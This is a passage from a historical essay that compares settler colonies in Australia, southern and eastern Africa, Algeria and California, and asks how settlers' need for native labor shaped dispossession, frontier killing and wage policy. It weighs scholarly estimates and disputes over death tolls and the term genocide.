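Wool became the colonies' main export in the 1830s, and graziers moved inland faster than the government could follow. Their sheep and cattle ate the plants whose roots Aboriginal people dug for food, fouled the waterholes and drove off kangaroos. Hungry people speared the stock and attacked shepherds, sometimes because the shepherds had abducted women. Armed settlers retaliated against whole camps.

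Graziers seldom needed Aboriginal people as workers. Britain sent about 160,000 convicts to Australia between 1788 and 1868, and the government assigned many of them to landowners. After transportation to New South Wales stopped in 1840, the colony used money from land sales to bring free migrants, as Wakefield had proposed. Some graziers did hire Aboriginal shepherds, especially in the 1850s, when white shepherds left for the goldfields. But the shortage was brief, and fences soon made most shepherds unnecessary.

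Colonists in Tasmania had even less use for Aboriginal labor. Their number rose from about 2,000 in 1817 to more than 20,000 in 1830, many of them convicts, and sheep farmers took over the open hunting grounds. In the Black War, which lasted from the mid-1820s to about 1831, Aboriginal people killed more than 200 colonists. Colonists killed several hundred Aboriginal people, out of a population that had probably never exceeded a few thousand. In 1830 the governor sent some 2,200 men in a line across the settled districts to drive out the remaining Aboriginal people, but the men caught only two. The government then used a negotiator, George Augustus Robinson, to persuade or pressure the survivors into exile on Flinders Island, where most of them died.

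Many Aboriginal Tasmanians today descend from women who lived with seal hunters on the islands of Bass Strait. The sealers had abducted or bartered for many of these women and depended on their skill in catching seals and birds. The sealers treated some of the women brutally but, unlike the sheep farmers, had a reason to keep them alive.

### The Native Police

The Queensland government organized much of the killing. New South Wales set up a Native Police force for its northern districts in 1848, and Queensland took it over when it became a separate colony in 1859. As Richards describes in *Queensland Frontier Wars*, a detachment had six or eight Aboriginal troopers under a European officer, and its task was to break any resistance to settlement. Officers called this "dispersal". Troopers usually came from distant districts, so they had no kin among the people they attacked, but they still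 deserted faster than the force could recruit.

Reprisals went far beyond the people who had attacked settlers. After Aboriginal attackers killed 19 colonists at Cullin-la-Ringo station in 1861, Native Police and private parties killed hundreds of people across the region. The colonial secretary thanked local graziers for their help. London complained about indiscriminate vengeance but did not withdraw support from the colony or take control of the Native Police. The colonial government dismissed a few officers for killings, but *Samuel Griffith and Queensland's 'War of Extermination'* (Evans, 2023) finds that hardly anyone faced the full legal penalty.

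The Native Police made it cheaper for graziers to take land and keep it, because public money paid for the force, as it had paid for Indian removal in the United States. Robert Herbert, the colonial secretary who oversaw the force from 1859 to 1866, belonged to a syndicate that took the land of the Gugu Badhun people in north Queensland with the help of Native Police violence. *Queensland's Frontier Killing Times* (Baldry, McKeon and McDougall, 2015) summarizes the findings of Timothy Bottoms, who mapped some 140 massacres and found that the violence followed the spread of grazing.

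### How many people the colonists killed

Estimates of Aboriginal deaths on the frontier depend heavily on what counts as evidence. In *The Fabrication of Aboriginal History* (2002), the writer Keith Windschuttle accused historians of exaggerating or inventing frontier massacres. For Tasmania, he accepted only about 120 Aboriginal deaths at colonists' hands because he found no reliable record of more. He also checked other historians' references and found some errors.

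Windschuttle's critics answered that his standard of proof favored the killers. *Resurrection of the History Wars* (2016) notes that colonial police kept many of the official records and also took part in the killings, so the records would be expected to be sparse. Gould (2000), a bookseller who debated him in Sydney, called his approach "narrowly forensic" and argued for judging on the balance of probabilities. Killers had more reason for secrecy after some of the men behind the Myall Creek massacre of 1838 were hanged. Windschuttle's doubts have more force against very large death tolls that first appear decades after an event.

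The University of Newcastle has tried to deal with both problems in its map of frontier massacres. The map covers 1788 to 1930 and defines a massacre as the deliberate killing of six or more relatively undefended people in one operation. Researchers compared newspapers, police files, diaries, Aboriginal accounts and other sources, and rated how well the evidence supported each case. Where a source gave a range, such as six to ten deaths, they entered the lower number. The final version, from November 2024, lists 438 sites and at least 10,657 deaths, including those of some colonists. It has 17 more sites than the previous version but 600 fewer deaths, because the team reduced some very high, poorly supported figures.

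These figures are minimums and leave out killings of fewer than six people. Police, soldiers and other government agents took part in about half the massacres.

In Queensland, Evans and Ørsted–Jensen (2014), in *'I Cannot Say the Numbers that Were Killed'*, estimated the deaths that nobody recorded. They used the number of Native Police camps, how long the camps lasted and how often the police went on patrol to estimate how many attacks there had been. They then multiplied the attacks by an average death toll from the surviving reports. The Guardian's *Why the number of Indigenous deaths in the frontier wars matters* (2014) gives their main figures:

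- The Native Police made 3,420 attacks between 1859 and 1898 and killed 41,040 people, or 12 per attack.
- In a sample of 644 clashes, police were involved in 57 percent and settlers in the other 43 percent. At that ratio, settlers made another 2,580 attacks. The total implies that they killed about 20,640 people, or 8 per attack.
- The Native Police killed roughly 3,500 more people before 1859.

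This adds up to 65,180 Aboriginal deaths in one colony. Baldry and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that the Native Police killed 24,000 Aboriginal people, and that the total was about twice that when killings by settlers were included.

The estimated death toll depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. If police killed 6 people per attack instead of 12, their total for 1859 to 1898 would fall to 20,520. Evans and Ørsted–Jensen also assumed that a camp lasted seven years, but researchers who have since mapped the camps put the average at 13, according to The Conversation's *Our mapping project shows how extensive frontier violence was in Queensland*. Using 13 years and leaving the rest of the calculation unchanged would raise the police total to about 76,000.

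Mark Finnane and Jonathan Richards consider the method unreliable. The Harry Gentle Resource Centre's *Speculating about genocide* summarizes their objections, which include counting errors and an unrepresentative sample. Clashes with a recorded death toll may have been deadlier than those without one, although officers also had reason to leave deaths out of their reports. Neither critic denies that colonists killed many people, and Richards calls the violence genocide. The evidence supports a toll in the tens of thousands for Queensland better than any exact total.

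### Northern stations that needed Aboriginal workers

In 1873 Queensland appointed a commission on the condition of Aboriginal people, and its instructions included "the utilization of their labor". Two years later the commissioners concluded that the frontier could not be held without an armed force. However, Aboriginal survivors of the violence were already becoming the workforce on the northern cattle stations.

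Graziers drove cattle into north Queensland, the Northern Territory and the Kimberley, in northern Western Australia, between the 1860s and the 1880s. At first they killed Aboriginal people there much as settlers had farther south. But few white workers would stay in such hot and remote country, and those who did wanted high wages. The north lacked the convict labor that early graziers had used in the south, and after 1901 federal immigration law closed off most Asian labor. Cattle roamed huge unfenced areas, so owners needed riders who knew the waterholes and could find the animals.

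Aboriginal people had their own reasons for moving to the station camps. Cattle had damaged their food supplies, the camps were often safer than the bush, and living there let them stay on or near their own land. Men mustered cattle and broke horses, while women cooked, cleaned and sometimes worked with the stock. Owners mostly paid them in flour, tea, sugar, beef, tobacco and clothing, with little or no cash. In the wet season, when there was less work, many left to hunt and hold ceremonies.

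This arrangement made labor extremely cheap. The workers lived off the land for part of the year, and the owner gave up little pasture by letting them stay because the cattle were thinly spread. He did not need a labor reserve to push them into work, because his herd already grazed over their territory. Southern graziers had dense flocks, fences and other workers, so they had less to gain from keeping people nearby.

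Aboriginal people were killed and neglected even where stations depended on their labor. In 1928, after the murder of a white dingo trapper, a police-led party killed dozens of Aboriginal people around Coniston station in the Northern Territory, though nearby stations employed Aboriginal workers. In the 1940s the British meat company Vestey, worried that its Aboriginal workforce was shrinking, hired the anthropologists Ronald and Catherine Berndt to investigate. They found poor food, bad housing, few births and many infant deaths. Twenty years later, Vestey's stations were still notorious for their living conditions.

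### The equal-wage decision

The federal award that set minimum pay on Northern Territory cattle stations excluded most Aboriginal workers. In 1965 a union asked the Conciliation and Arbitration Commission, the national wage tribunal, to end the exclusion. Station owners argued that many Aboriginal stockmen were worth less than the full wage and that equal pay would put them out of work. In March 1966 the commission ruled for equal pay. It accepted that some workers would lose their jobs and delayed the full change until December 1968 so that everyone could prepare.

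In August 1966 Vincent Lingiari led about 200 Gurindji workers and their families off Vestey's Wave Hill station. They had complained about wages and conditions, and they soon also asked for their land back.

In the years around 1968, when equal pay arrived in the Northern Territory and the Kimberley, many stations there dismissed Aboriginal workers. Whole communities moved, often to crowded camps on the edges of towns such as Fitzroy Crossing and Halls Creek. Some people left because managers ordered them to, and others left after disputes or because they wanted schools and medical care.

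Cattle stations had made Aboriginal people dependent on them for food, and they fed the workers' relatives as well as the workers. This gave owners a reason to remove people whose labor they no longer needed, even though a camp took up little of a station's land. Suppose a station gave rations to 60 people in order to have the labor of 15. Once it owed each stockman a full wage, it had no commercial reason to go on feeding the other 45. Government subsidies covered part of the expense, but officials also expected better housing. After Wave Hill, owners could worry about land claims too.

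The number of stockmen would have fallen even if the commission had ruled the other way on wages. Trucks were replacing drovers in the 1950s and 1960s, and fences and new bores made cattle easier to find. Helicopters later allowed a few people to muster a herd that had once needed a large team. From 1970 a campaign against cattle disease required more fencing, and in 1974 beef prices collapsed.

The timing still suggests that wages were an important cause. Owners dismissed many workers before helicopters were common, and they had told the commission in advance that they would cut jobs. Higher wages also made machines worth paying for. Suppose a helicopter costs 100 a day and does the work of 20 stockmen. At a wage of 2 a day each, the men cost 40, and the owner saves 60 by keeping them. At 10 a day each, they cost 200, and he saves 100 by hiring the helicopter.

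From 1919, Queensland's rules set Aboriginal pastoral wages at about two-thirds of the white rate, although the government controlled much of the money and workers often never received it. Stations there kept hiring Aboriginal stockmen for decades, so a substantial wage did not by itself end their employment. Higher wages probably reduced employment more in the Northern Territory and the Kimberley, because pay there rose from a much lower level just as machines were becoming available. No northern region kept the old wages while adopting the new machines, so the job losses caused by equal pay alone cannot be measured.

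When station owners stopped needing these workers, they drove many of them away but did not return to the killing of the previous century. By the 1960s the owners already held the land, and they had no Native Police to call on. Unions, journalists and people in the cities supported the Aboriginal cause. Federal pensions and, later, unemployment benefits kept many displaced families fed, though often in poverty. In 1975 the federal government gave the Gurindji a lease over part of Wave Hill.

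## South Africa, Rhodesia, Kenya and Algeria: settlers who needed native workers

Cattle owners in northern Australia could leave Aboriginal workers on the land they had taken because the herds were spread thinly enough to leave room for the workers. Settlers in southern and eastern Africa usually wanted the fields and pastures for themselves, but also wanted the former owners to work on them. *Settler Economies in World History* (Lloyd, Metzer and Sutch, 2013) treats these colonies and French Algeria as a distinct type. The settlers never outnumbered the native population, and they depended on the home country for the laws and force that gave them large landholdings and cheap labor.

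Settlers could get land more easily than labor. Frankema, Green and Hillbom (2016) explain in *Endogenous Processes of Colonial Settlement* that much of sub-Saharan Africa had plenty of land and few workers, and that families who could feed themselves had little reason to work for a settler. Governments therefore often took land partly to obtain labor, and the reserves they left became the labor reserves described in the payoff comparison.

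### How a farming family came to need wages

The measures differed from colony to colony, but a hypothetical South African family shows how they worked together. In the 1870s the family has plenty of land. It harvests 30 bags of maize a year, eats 20 and sells the other 10 for 10 shillings each. The colonial government charges the family a yearly hut tax of 10 shillings and accepts only money, but the sale of one bag covers it.

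Then the colony wins a war and gives the best land in the district to white farmers. The family keeps a few fields in a reserve, and its harvest falls to 18 bags. The family must now buy 2 bags and pay the tax, which together cost 30 shillings. For some years it sells cattle to raise the money. In 1896 and 1897 rinderpest, a cattle disease, kills most of the herds in southern Africa, so a son earns the money by working on a white farm for a few weeks.

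As more people crowd into the reserve, the soil wears out and the harvest drops to 10 bags. The family now needs 110 shillings a year. If the son saves all his wages, he can earn this in a little over two months at a gold mine that pays 50 shillings a month, or in nearly four months if it pays 30.

He has few other ways to raise the money. The Glen Grey Act of 1894 and later rules limit each man in many reserves to one plot, so the family cannot expand by buying its neighbors' fields. The government also restricts the renting of land from white owners. In town the son must carry a pass that names his employer, and the police can arrest him if he doesn't have one. Leaving a mine before his contract ends is a crime, and another mine would pay him about the same because the mines recruit together. His wife and parents stay behind to work the plot, and when he comes home the next year's tax is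 due.

### The gold mines

Prospectors found gold in 1886 on the Witwatersrand, the ridge where Johannesburg now stands. The deposits were huge, but the ore held little gold per ton and much of the ore lay deep underground. Mine owners could not raise the world price of gold, so they tried to save on wages. White miners had votes and unions and kept most of the skilled jobs. According to the sociologist Frederick Johnstone, whose work Friedman summarizes, the owners enforced a "wage colour bar" that left black workers powerless to refuse inferior pay.

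The mine owners recruited through their joint association, the Chamber of Mines, and agreed on limits to African pay to avoid bidding against one another. African workers could still stay away. After the South African War of 1899–1902, the mines offered about 30 shillings a month, down from about 50 before the war, and too few men came. The owners brought in more than 60,000 Chinese workers under indenture from 1904 rather than restore the old wage.

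Using Francis Wilson's figures, the economic historian Charles Feinstein found that African miners' cash wages bought no more in 1969 than in 1911. White miners earned about 12 times as much as African miners in 1911 and about 20 times as much in 1969. African wages rose steeply only in the 1970s, when the gold price soared and Malawi and Mozambique sent fewer men. For six decades the mines could not have run without African workers, but the workers gained almost nothing from this because their employers acted as a single buyer of labor.

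### The Natives Land Act of 1913

The Union of South Africa, formed in 1910, had about 4 million African and 1.3 million white inhabitants. In 1913 its parliament passed the Natives Land Act, which generally barred Africans from buying or renting land outside listed reserves. The reserves covered 7 percent of the country, according to South African History Online's *Intervention from Above*. The commission that followed found that white-owned farms made up 74 percent of the land, and reserves and African-owned farms together 8.9 percent, according to the Helen Suzman Foundation. Nearly half of the African population lived on that 8.9 percent.

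In *Casting a long shadow*, Bundy stresses that colonial wars had taken most of the land long before 1913, and that the conquered Zulu, Xhosa and other kingdoms lost territory but remained largely in place, unlike many Native American peoples. The Act was aimed more at Africans who lived on white-owned farms. Some paid cash rent, and others gave the owner a share of the harvest or worked for him, typically for 60 or 90 days a year. White farmers wanted to end cash renting and sharecropping, which let families live without working for them. Some black sharecroppers produced large maize surpluses and rented out the oxen that plowed white farmers' fields, as Fourie notes in *What did Sol Plaatje Find on his Journey through South Africa?* Mine owners also feared that prosperous black farmers would send them fewer workers.

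The Act's immediate effect was harshest in the Orange Free State, where white landowners evicted hundreds of sharecropping families. Sharecropping remained legal in Natal and the Transvaal. The Cape was exempt because African men there could qualify for the vote by owning property. In 1936 parliament took that vote away and enlarged the reserves to 13 percent of the country. In that year's census, 45 percent of Africans were in the reserves, 37 percent on farms and 17 percent in towns, according to South African History Online. Most families on white-owned farms were still tenants, but more and more of them paid rent in labor.

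### Wolpe on reserves and low wages

The best-known explanation of why the government left Africans any land comes from a 1972 article by Harold Wolpe, a South African opposition activist in exile, which Beinart reprinted in *Segregation and Apartheid*. Wolpe argued that the reserves subsidized the mines. An employer whose workers live in town with their families must pay enough to support those families, or there will be no next generation of workers. But if a family needs 10 units a year and grows 4 on its own plot in the reserve, a wage of 6 is enough. Relatives in the reserve also looked after children, the sick and the old, which saved employers and the state the expense.

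In 1944 the Chamber of Mines told a wage commission much the same thing, that the mines could pay less than other industries only as long as workers went home after their contracts and kept another source of support. Godfrey Lagden, an official in charge of African affairs in the Transvaal, had earlier opposed emptying the reserves to get more labor, because a man could not bring his wife, children and belongings onto the labor market. Wolpe also pointed to a neglected part of the Land Act that barred white people from buying land in the reserves. Without it, he thought, many more Africans would have become landless, and the mines would have lost their subsidy.

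The reserves had to produce enough food to partly feed families, but not enough to keep the men at home. Wolpe believed this balance was breaking down from the 1920s as the population grew and the soil eroded. He thought the government elected in 1948 used apartheid to keep labor cheap by force once the reserves no longer did.

That timing is doubtful. Bundy reports that harvests in the reserves stayed fairly constant until the 1950s, although more people had to share them. Wolpe admitted that he had almost no data on how many miners' families grew a useful amount of food. Up to half of the miners came from outside South Africa, so the country's reserves could not have supported their families. Critics also objected that Wolpe mistook a result that suited employers for the purpose of the policy. The Chamber's testimony is good evidence that mine owners understood the benefit by 1944, but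 it cannot show why parliament preserved the reserves in 1913.

People who can feed themselves hold out for better pay, so reserves do not lower wages on their own. Reserves lowered wages in South Africa because the plots were too small to feed the people living on them, the tax fell due every year and the mines did not compete for workers.

White farmers in South Africa needed their labor tenants until they could afford machines. Bundy counts 22,000 tractors in 1947 and 122,000 in 1961. Landowners evicted hundreds of thousands of tenants, and many families lost their homes and livestock. The share of Africans living on white-owned farms fell from 32 percent in 1960 to 21 percent in 1980. The share in the reserves rose from 39 to 53 percent, partly because the government also sent people there from the towns. The government did not set out to kill them, but mines and factories still depended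 on African labor, so this is weak evidence about how it would have treated a people it did not need.

### Rhodesia: from selling grain to selling labor

In 1890 the British South Africa Company, a chartered firm, occupied what became Southern Rhodesia to look for gold. It found much less than it had hoped, and by 1907 it was promoting white farming instead. At first African farmers did well by selling grain and meat to the new towns and mines.

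Arrighi (1973), in *Labor supplies in historical perspective*, argued that Africans in Rhodesia stayed out of the mines in the early years because they could earn money with less effort by selling crops. He rejected other economists' description of the colony as two separate economies, a modern one and a traditional one with workers to spare. Suppose a man could earn a shilling with two days' work in his fields or three in a mine. He would farm. If he then had to move to poor soil far from the railway, earning the same shilling might take him four days in the fields, and he would choose the mine. In Arrighi's account, sales of produce brought in about 70 percent of Africans' cash earnings in 1903 and less than 20 percent by 1932.

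Government policy did much to change these terms. The government began creating reserves in 1897, and in 1909 it imposed a rent on Africans living outside them, which pushed more people into the reserves. By 1941 officials considered 62 of the 98 reserves overpopulated. Frankema and colleagues report that African farm sales per person declined and that real wages hardly moved until the end of the Second World War. These findings fit Arrighi's account.

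Clarke (1976) found Arrighi's evidence against the older view convincing but thought he had not gone far enough in criticizing the theory behind it. The economic historian Paul Mosley disputed the decline itself, arguing that African farming in the reserves continued to grow. The origins of the workforce also complicate Arrighi's case. By the mid-1950s migrants made up more than half of the workers on European tobacco farms, and the largest group of them came from Nyasaland, now Malawi, which had no such reserves. Many local families evidently still had better options than tobacco work. The reserves are therefore a better explanation for the decline of African farmers than for where settlers found all their workers.

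White farmers in Nyasaland had far less success. They paid seven times as much as Rhodesian farmers to ship tobacco to the coast, and few of them had much skill or capital. The government had tried to help them by halving the tax on Africans who worked on estates, but it dropped this policy in 1921. African smallholders came to grow most of the tobacco. In the Gold Coast, now Ghana, African cocoa farmers were so productive that the colonial government prohibited European plantations. Like Fiji's government in its early years, the Gold Coast government drew much of its revenue from native farmers' crops. Taxes on trade supplied about three-quarters of its budget in the 1920s.

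### Kenya: the hut tax, the kipande and the declaration of 1923

Britain built a costly railway through Kenya to Uganda and hoped that settlers' exports would pay for it. From 1902 the government offered settlers land in the cool highlands, including pastures and fields that belonged to the Maasai and Kikuyu. It collected a hut tax and later added a poll tax on men who had no hut of their own. Africans might have earned the tax money by growing coffee, but the settlers secured an almost complete ban on Africans growing it.

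After the First World War, African men also had to register and carry the *kipande*, a paper with their fingerprints and a record of their jobs and wages. Most wore it in a metal case around the neck. An employer had to sign the paper before a worker could leave for another job, so police could trace a man who had left without a signature. A new employer could see what the last one had paid and offer no more.

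Many settlers in Kenya owned more land than they could farm. They let African families, whom they called squatters, live there with their animals in exchange for work. A 1918 law required at least 180 days of work a year. Some Kikuyu preferred squatting to living in a crowded reserve because the grazing was better. As the settlers plowed more land and bought expensive dairy cattle, they demanded more days of work and forced squatters to get rid of their herds.

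In July 1923 the British government declared that Kenya was primarily an African territory and that African interests must be "paramount" if they conflicted with those of immigrants. The immediate dispute was over the demands of two immigrant groups. Indian residents wanted equal political rights and access to the highlands, while white settlers, who had threatened rebellion, wanted to govern the colony themselves. The declaration gave London a reason to refuse both sets of demands.

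The declaration changed little for Africans in the short run. Settlers kept the highlands, and the *kipande* and the coffee ban remained in force. The government began to relax the ban only in 1935, after the Depression had ruined many settlers and cut customs revenue by about a third. Frankema and colleagues also point to neighboring Tanganyika, where African smallholders had coped better with falling prices. Financial pressure seems to have done more than the declaration to change policy.

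But it still mattered that London had refused to let Kenya's settlers govern themselves. Southern Rhodesia's settlers gained self-government the same year, and in 1930 their parliament reserved about half of the country for a white population of some 50,000. Officials in Kenya could support African coffee growers over the settlers' objections, but Rhodesia's government depended on white voters and kept supporting their farms.

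### Algeria: confiscation without expulsion

France invaded Algeria in 1830 and spent decades conquering it. Its troops burned crops and drove off herds to starve people into surrender, and in 1845 they suffocated several hundred people sheltering in caves in the Dahra hills. Algeria had perhaps 3 million inhabitants in 1830, though estimates vary widely, and the 1872 census counted about 2.1 million. Famine, cholera and typhus killed several hundred thousand people between 1866 and 1868, after drought and locusts struck communities that had already lost land and food stores to the French.

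Some Frenchmen wanted the Algerians gone. In 1843 an officer, Lucien de Montagnac, proposed killing the men and shipping the women and children to the Marquesas Islands or elsewhere. Others favored *refoulement*, driving the population back toward the desert. In the 1850s the government tried a milder version, *cantonnement*, which confined tribes to part of their territory and kept the rest for colonization. Napoleon III abandoned the policy and in 1863 recognized the tribes' ownership of the land they used.

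This protection was brief. After a revolt in 1871, the government confiscated around 450,000 hectares and imposed fines so heavy that many families had to sell land to pay them. An 1873 law made it easy to buy one relative's share of a family's land and then force a sale of the whole. By the 1950s Europeans owned roughly a quarter of the farmland, including much of the best.

Many dispossessed Algerians stayed on as laborers or sharecroppers. A *khammès*, the poorest kind of sharecropper, traditionally kept only a fifth of the harvest. Companies that received large land grants on condition that they settle Europeans often found it more profitable to rent to Algerians. From the 1880s settlers planted vineyards, which needed many workers to prune the vines and pick the grapes.

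The vineyards came too late for the demand for workers to be the main reason France had not expelled the Algerians by then. A better explanation is that Algerians outnumbered Europeans by almost nine to one, even after the losses of the 1860s, and pushing them into the desert would have meant another long war. Too few French families wanted to emigrate to replace them, although many Spaniards, Italians and Maltese came. Once Algerian labor had become valuable, landowners also had a reason to oppose expulsion.

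### The Cape San and the African farming peoples

Stock farmers at the Cape largely destroyed the San, who lived by hunting and gathering in small bands, while African farming peoples farther east survived as a workforce. During the eighteenth century, Dutch-speaking farmers called trekboers moved their herds into San territory. As later in Australia, the loss of water and game drove the hunters to raid livestock. In *‘We are Determined to Exterminate Them’*, Adhikari describes how the farmers responded with commandos, mounted militias that often surrounded a sleeping camp at night and attacked at dawn. In 1774 one large commando killed about 500 people and captured some 240. The colonial government approved the eradication of the San in 1777.

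Many of the captives were children, whom farmers raised as servants and herders. The demand for workers saved some lives but helped destroy San society, because captive children grew up without its language or way of life. Britain, which first took the colony from the Dutch in 1795, preferred to "civilize" the San, but settlers continued to take their land and children. Adhikari considers the destruction of the Cape San to be genocide.

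A San band rarely had more than ten men of fighting age and stored too little food to keep a force in the field. The Xhosa, by contrast, fought nine wars against the colony between 1779 and 1879, and in 1879 the Zulu destroyed a British force of well over a thousand men at Isandlwana. Both peoples eventually lost, but British commanders had learned how hard it would be to drive such peoples out. The Xhosa and Zulu populations also recovered from war more easily than the San. Adhikari notes that San women seldom had more than four children because a family on the move could not manage closely spaced births.

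Farming peoples were more useful to settlers too. They already grew grain and kept cattle, and a magistrate could collect taxes and recruit labor through their chiefs. A trekboer needed only a few herders for a lot of pasture. He could find them among captive children, slaves and the Khoikhoi, a herding people who had lost their own land and cattle. He had little use for San adults, whose skills were in hunting.

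Racial contempt alone does not explain the difference, because settlers also despised the Africans they employed. In the 1820s and later, the Griqua, a mainly Khoikhoi-speaking people who had begun to raise livestock for the market, slaughtered San north of the colony for raiding their herds. In the dry Ghanzi district of what is now Botswana, white farmers about as prejudiced as those at the Cape lived fairly peacefully with the San. These farmers had little access to markets, left most of the land unfenced and hunted for much of their own food. They also needed San herders and nannies. Both the need for San labor and the weaker competition for land favored peace in Ghanzi, so the case cannot show which mattered more.

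## California and German South West Africa: extermination where native labor was in use

If the payoff comparison is right, a colonizer will not destroy people whose labor he is using at a profit. The Cape San are a poor test, since farmers there had little use for San adults. California and German South West Africa are better tests because colonists in both places relied partly on native workers when the mass killing began. Some of these colonists objected to losing their workers.

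### Native workers and the Gold Rush

Spanish missionaries founded California's first coastal mission in 1769. They baptized native people, kept them from leaving and had them farm, herd cattle and build. Mexico broke up the missions in the 1830s, and much of the mission land went to the owners of large cattle estates called ranchos. Native men worked there as herdsmen and field hands and native women as servants, mostly for food and clothing. *The Savages Were in the Way*, an excerpt from the historian Benjamin Madley's book *An American Genocide*, puts the native population at perhaps 310,000 in 1769 and 150,000 in 1846, when the United States seized California. About 62,600 people died at or near the missions. As in the Andes, native people died in large numbers even though colonists depended on their labor.

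The discovery of gold in California in 1848 at first increased the demand for native workers. That summer the military governor reported that about 4,000 people were mining and that more than half were native, many working for ranchers. Then migrants arrived from the eastern United States, Latin America, Europe and China. The non-native population grew from about 14,000 in 1848 to more than 200,000 in 1852. Most newcomers dug for themselves and employed no native workers. They resented ranchers who used native crews, and they drove many native miners from the goldfields.

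The newcomers only partly replaced native labor. *Diminishing the Indians in California*, a page on the popular history site Legends of America, describes Americans breaking up the large ranchos and white workers taking native people's jobs, especially skilled ones. But as Domar's model implies, a white laborer who could dig for gold would not work for low wages, so employers still wanted workers who could not leave.

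### The Act for the Government and Protection of Indians

California's first legislature supplied such workers in April 1850, a few months before California became a state. Johnston-Dodds (2002), in *Early California Laws and Policies Related to California Indians*, sets out the Act's main provisions:

- Custody of children. Anyone who wanted a native child could go before a justice of the peace with the child's parents or "friends". If the justice believed that nobody had used force, the applicant received control of the child and its earnings until a boy turned 18 or a girl 15.
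- Vagrancy. Any resident citizen could have a native person arrested for loitering, begging or living immorally. If the justice found the person to be a vagrant, an officer had to hire him out to the highest bidder within 24 hours, for up to four months.
- Fines. A white person could pay a convicted native person's fine and make him work until he had paid it off.

The Act also set a fine of at least $50 for forcing a native person to work, but no court could convict a white man on native testimony. The legislature changed this rule in 1855 for cases under the Act, though legal handbooks kept citing the general ban on such testimony. According to the ACLU of Northern California's *Slavery By Another Name*, buyers bid for native workers at auctions in Los Angeles from about 1850 to 1870.

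In 1860 the legislature lengthened the terms. An employer could now keep a boy taken before he was 14 until he was 25, and could bind an adult over 20 for ten years. A Sacramento stable owner had an orphan called Bill, aged about 15, bound to him until he turned 30. Of 110 people indentured in the Eureka area, 49 were aged seven to twelve. The legislature repealed the section on custody in 1863, but the practice continued.

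This demand for labor itself led to killing. Newspapers reported that kidnappers shot parents to take their children, whom they sold for $30 to $150. William Brewer, who traveled through the state for its geological survey in the early 1860s, thought most of the fighting in three northern counties had started this way. The kidnapper was paid for the child and lost nothing by killing a parent who might have worked for somebody else.

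### The militia campaigns

In January 1851 Governor Peter Burnett told the legislature to expect "a war of extermination" until the Indians were extinct. He and his successors called out volunteer companies to punish native people for attacking travelers and stealing livestock. The thefts often came from hunger, since cattle and mining had ruined much of the native food supply. The U.S. Senate rejected treaties that would have reserved land for native communities, so they had no recognized territory to withdraw to.

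Johnston-Dodds counts 27 state laws and resolutions from 1851 to 1859 on the cost of these expeditions, and claims totaling $1,293,179. Congress agreed in 1854 to repay up to about $924,000 for the early campaigns. In 1861 it paid $230,000 of the roughly $450,000 that California claimed for the later ones, partly because federal officials thought the volunteers' pay was exorbitant. When a volunteer killed a rancher's worker, the rancher lost money but the volunteer was still paid.

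The campaigns also showed other settlers that they could kill native people with impunity. The journalist Erin Blakemore quotes Madley's finding that the campaigns helped inspire vigilantes, who killed at least 6,460 native people between 1846 and 1873. According to The Nation's *Naming America’s Own Genocide*, earlier historians had mostly blamed lawless young men, but Madley calls the state's elected officials "the primary architects of annihilation".

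Some of the victims were workers. At Clear Lake, two ranchers named Stone and Kelsey starved and whipped the Pomo people who herded their cattle, and in late 1849 some of the Pomos killed the two men. The army took revenge on whole communities. Kelsey's relatives and friends also attacked native workers on ranches in the Napa and Sonoma valleys. These workers had nothing to do with the killings, and their employers wanted to keep them.

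Farther north, in Mendocino County, stockmen told a legislative committee in 1860 that they killed native people whenever they lost cattle or horses. The California Military Department's *California and the Indian Wars* describes how settlers there organized a company of 40 men under W. W. Jarboe and complained that the 23 regular soldiers in Round Valley protected the Indians. The committee's majority refused to call the slaughter a war, because the victims did not resist. Its one dissenter, Joseph Lamar, defended the settlers. He also proposed that the state distribute native families among "responsible citizens" as bound servants, so he knew their labor was valuable. The Yuki of Round Valley numbered at least 3,000 at the start of the 1850s, and only a few hundred were left by the mid-1860s. Madley (2008), in *California's Yuki Indians*, concludes that this was genocide under the United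 Nations definition.

### Killing, disease and the word "genocide"

Madley estimates that California's native population fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to 30,000 in 1870. Census takers found only 16,277 native people in 1880. The demographer Sherburne Cook counted 4,556 violent deaths between 1847 and 1865. Madley counts between 9,000 and 16,000 killed by 1873, a range he considers conservative, according to Newsweek. His minimum toll excludes a report of up to 93 deaths near Redding because it appeared long after the event and no other source confirms it, according to the Native American Heritage Commission's *Timeline of Genocide Incidents in the Northeast California Region*.

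On these figures, direct killing accounts for roughly 8 to 13 percent of a decline of 120,000. Disease, hunger, exposure and forced labor killed many of the rest, and births also fell. But violence contributed to these deaths too. In Truthout's *The Hidden History of How California Was Built on Genocide*, Madley describes soldiers and settlers destroying villages and food stores and driving people into deserts and mountains. A count of killings would not include someone who then died of pneumonia.

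The historian Gary Clayton Anderson gives disease a much larger and earlier role. He argues that only 35,000 native people were left by 1851, that disease had killed 75 to 80 percent of the population since 1845, and that colonists murdered about 2,000. If he is right, most of the loss came before most of the militia campaigns. Ostler (2021), in *Denial of Genocide in the California Gold Rush Era*, checked Anderson's sources and found that he had treated partial counts as complete. Anderson's total for the San Joaquin Valley and the country around it is at most 5,500 people, while a federal commissioner who had spent months there estimated 25,000 to 30,000. The federal superintendent put the state's native population at 75,000 to 100,000 in late 1852, which is close to Cook's 100,000 for 1850.

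Ostler has the much stronger argument, and it follows that tens of thousands of people died during the decade of the campaigns. His figures are stronger evidence of when they died than of what killed them.

Most historians of the period accept the word "genocide" for at least some times and places, and Governor Gavin Newsom used it when he apologized on California's behalf in 2019. Anderson prefers "ethnic cleansing". Alan Taylor thinks "genocide" fits the Nazis' bureaucratic murder but distorts an age of weak governments. Madley responds to the objection that settlers only wanted land or gold. The Genocide Convention requires intent but no particular motive, so killing done to gain land or gold can still be genocide.

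Michael Magliari reserves the word "genocide" for campaigns of extermination, which he finds mainly in the north. Most native communities there had never worked for a mission or a rancho, which gives some support to the idea that native people were safer where colonists used their labor. But the attacks in Napa and Sonoma show how quickly that safety could fail.

### The Herero and Nama before 1904

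In German South West Africa, now Namibia, the governor wanted to preserve native people as workers. The Herero, perhaps 80,000 people, grazed large herds of cattle on the central highlands. The Nama, in the drier south, kept livestock, hunted, and fought with horses and rifles. Germany claimed the territory in 1884, but few settlers came before the mid-1890s. Theodor Leutwein, governor from 1894, had too few soldiers to conquer it. He set native groups against one another, sold the land and cattle of those he defeated, and planned to turn independent herders into laborers gradually.

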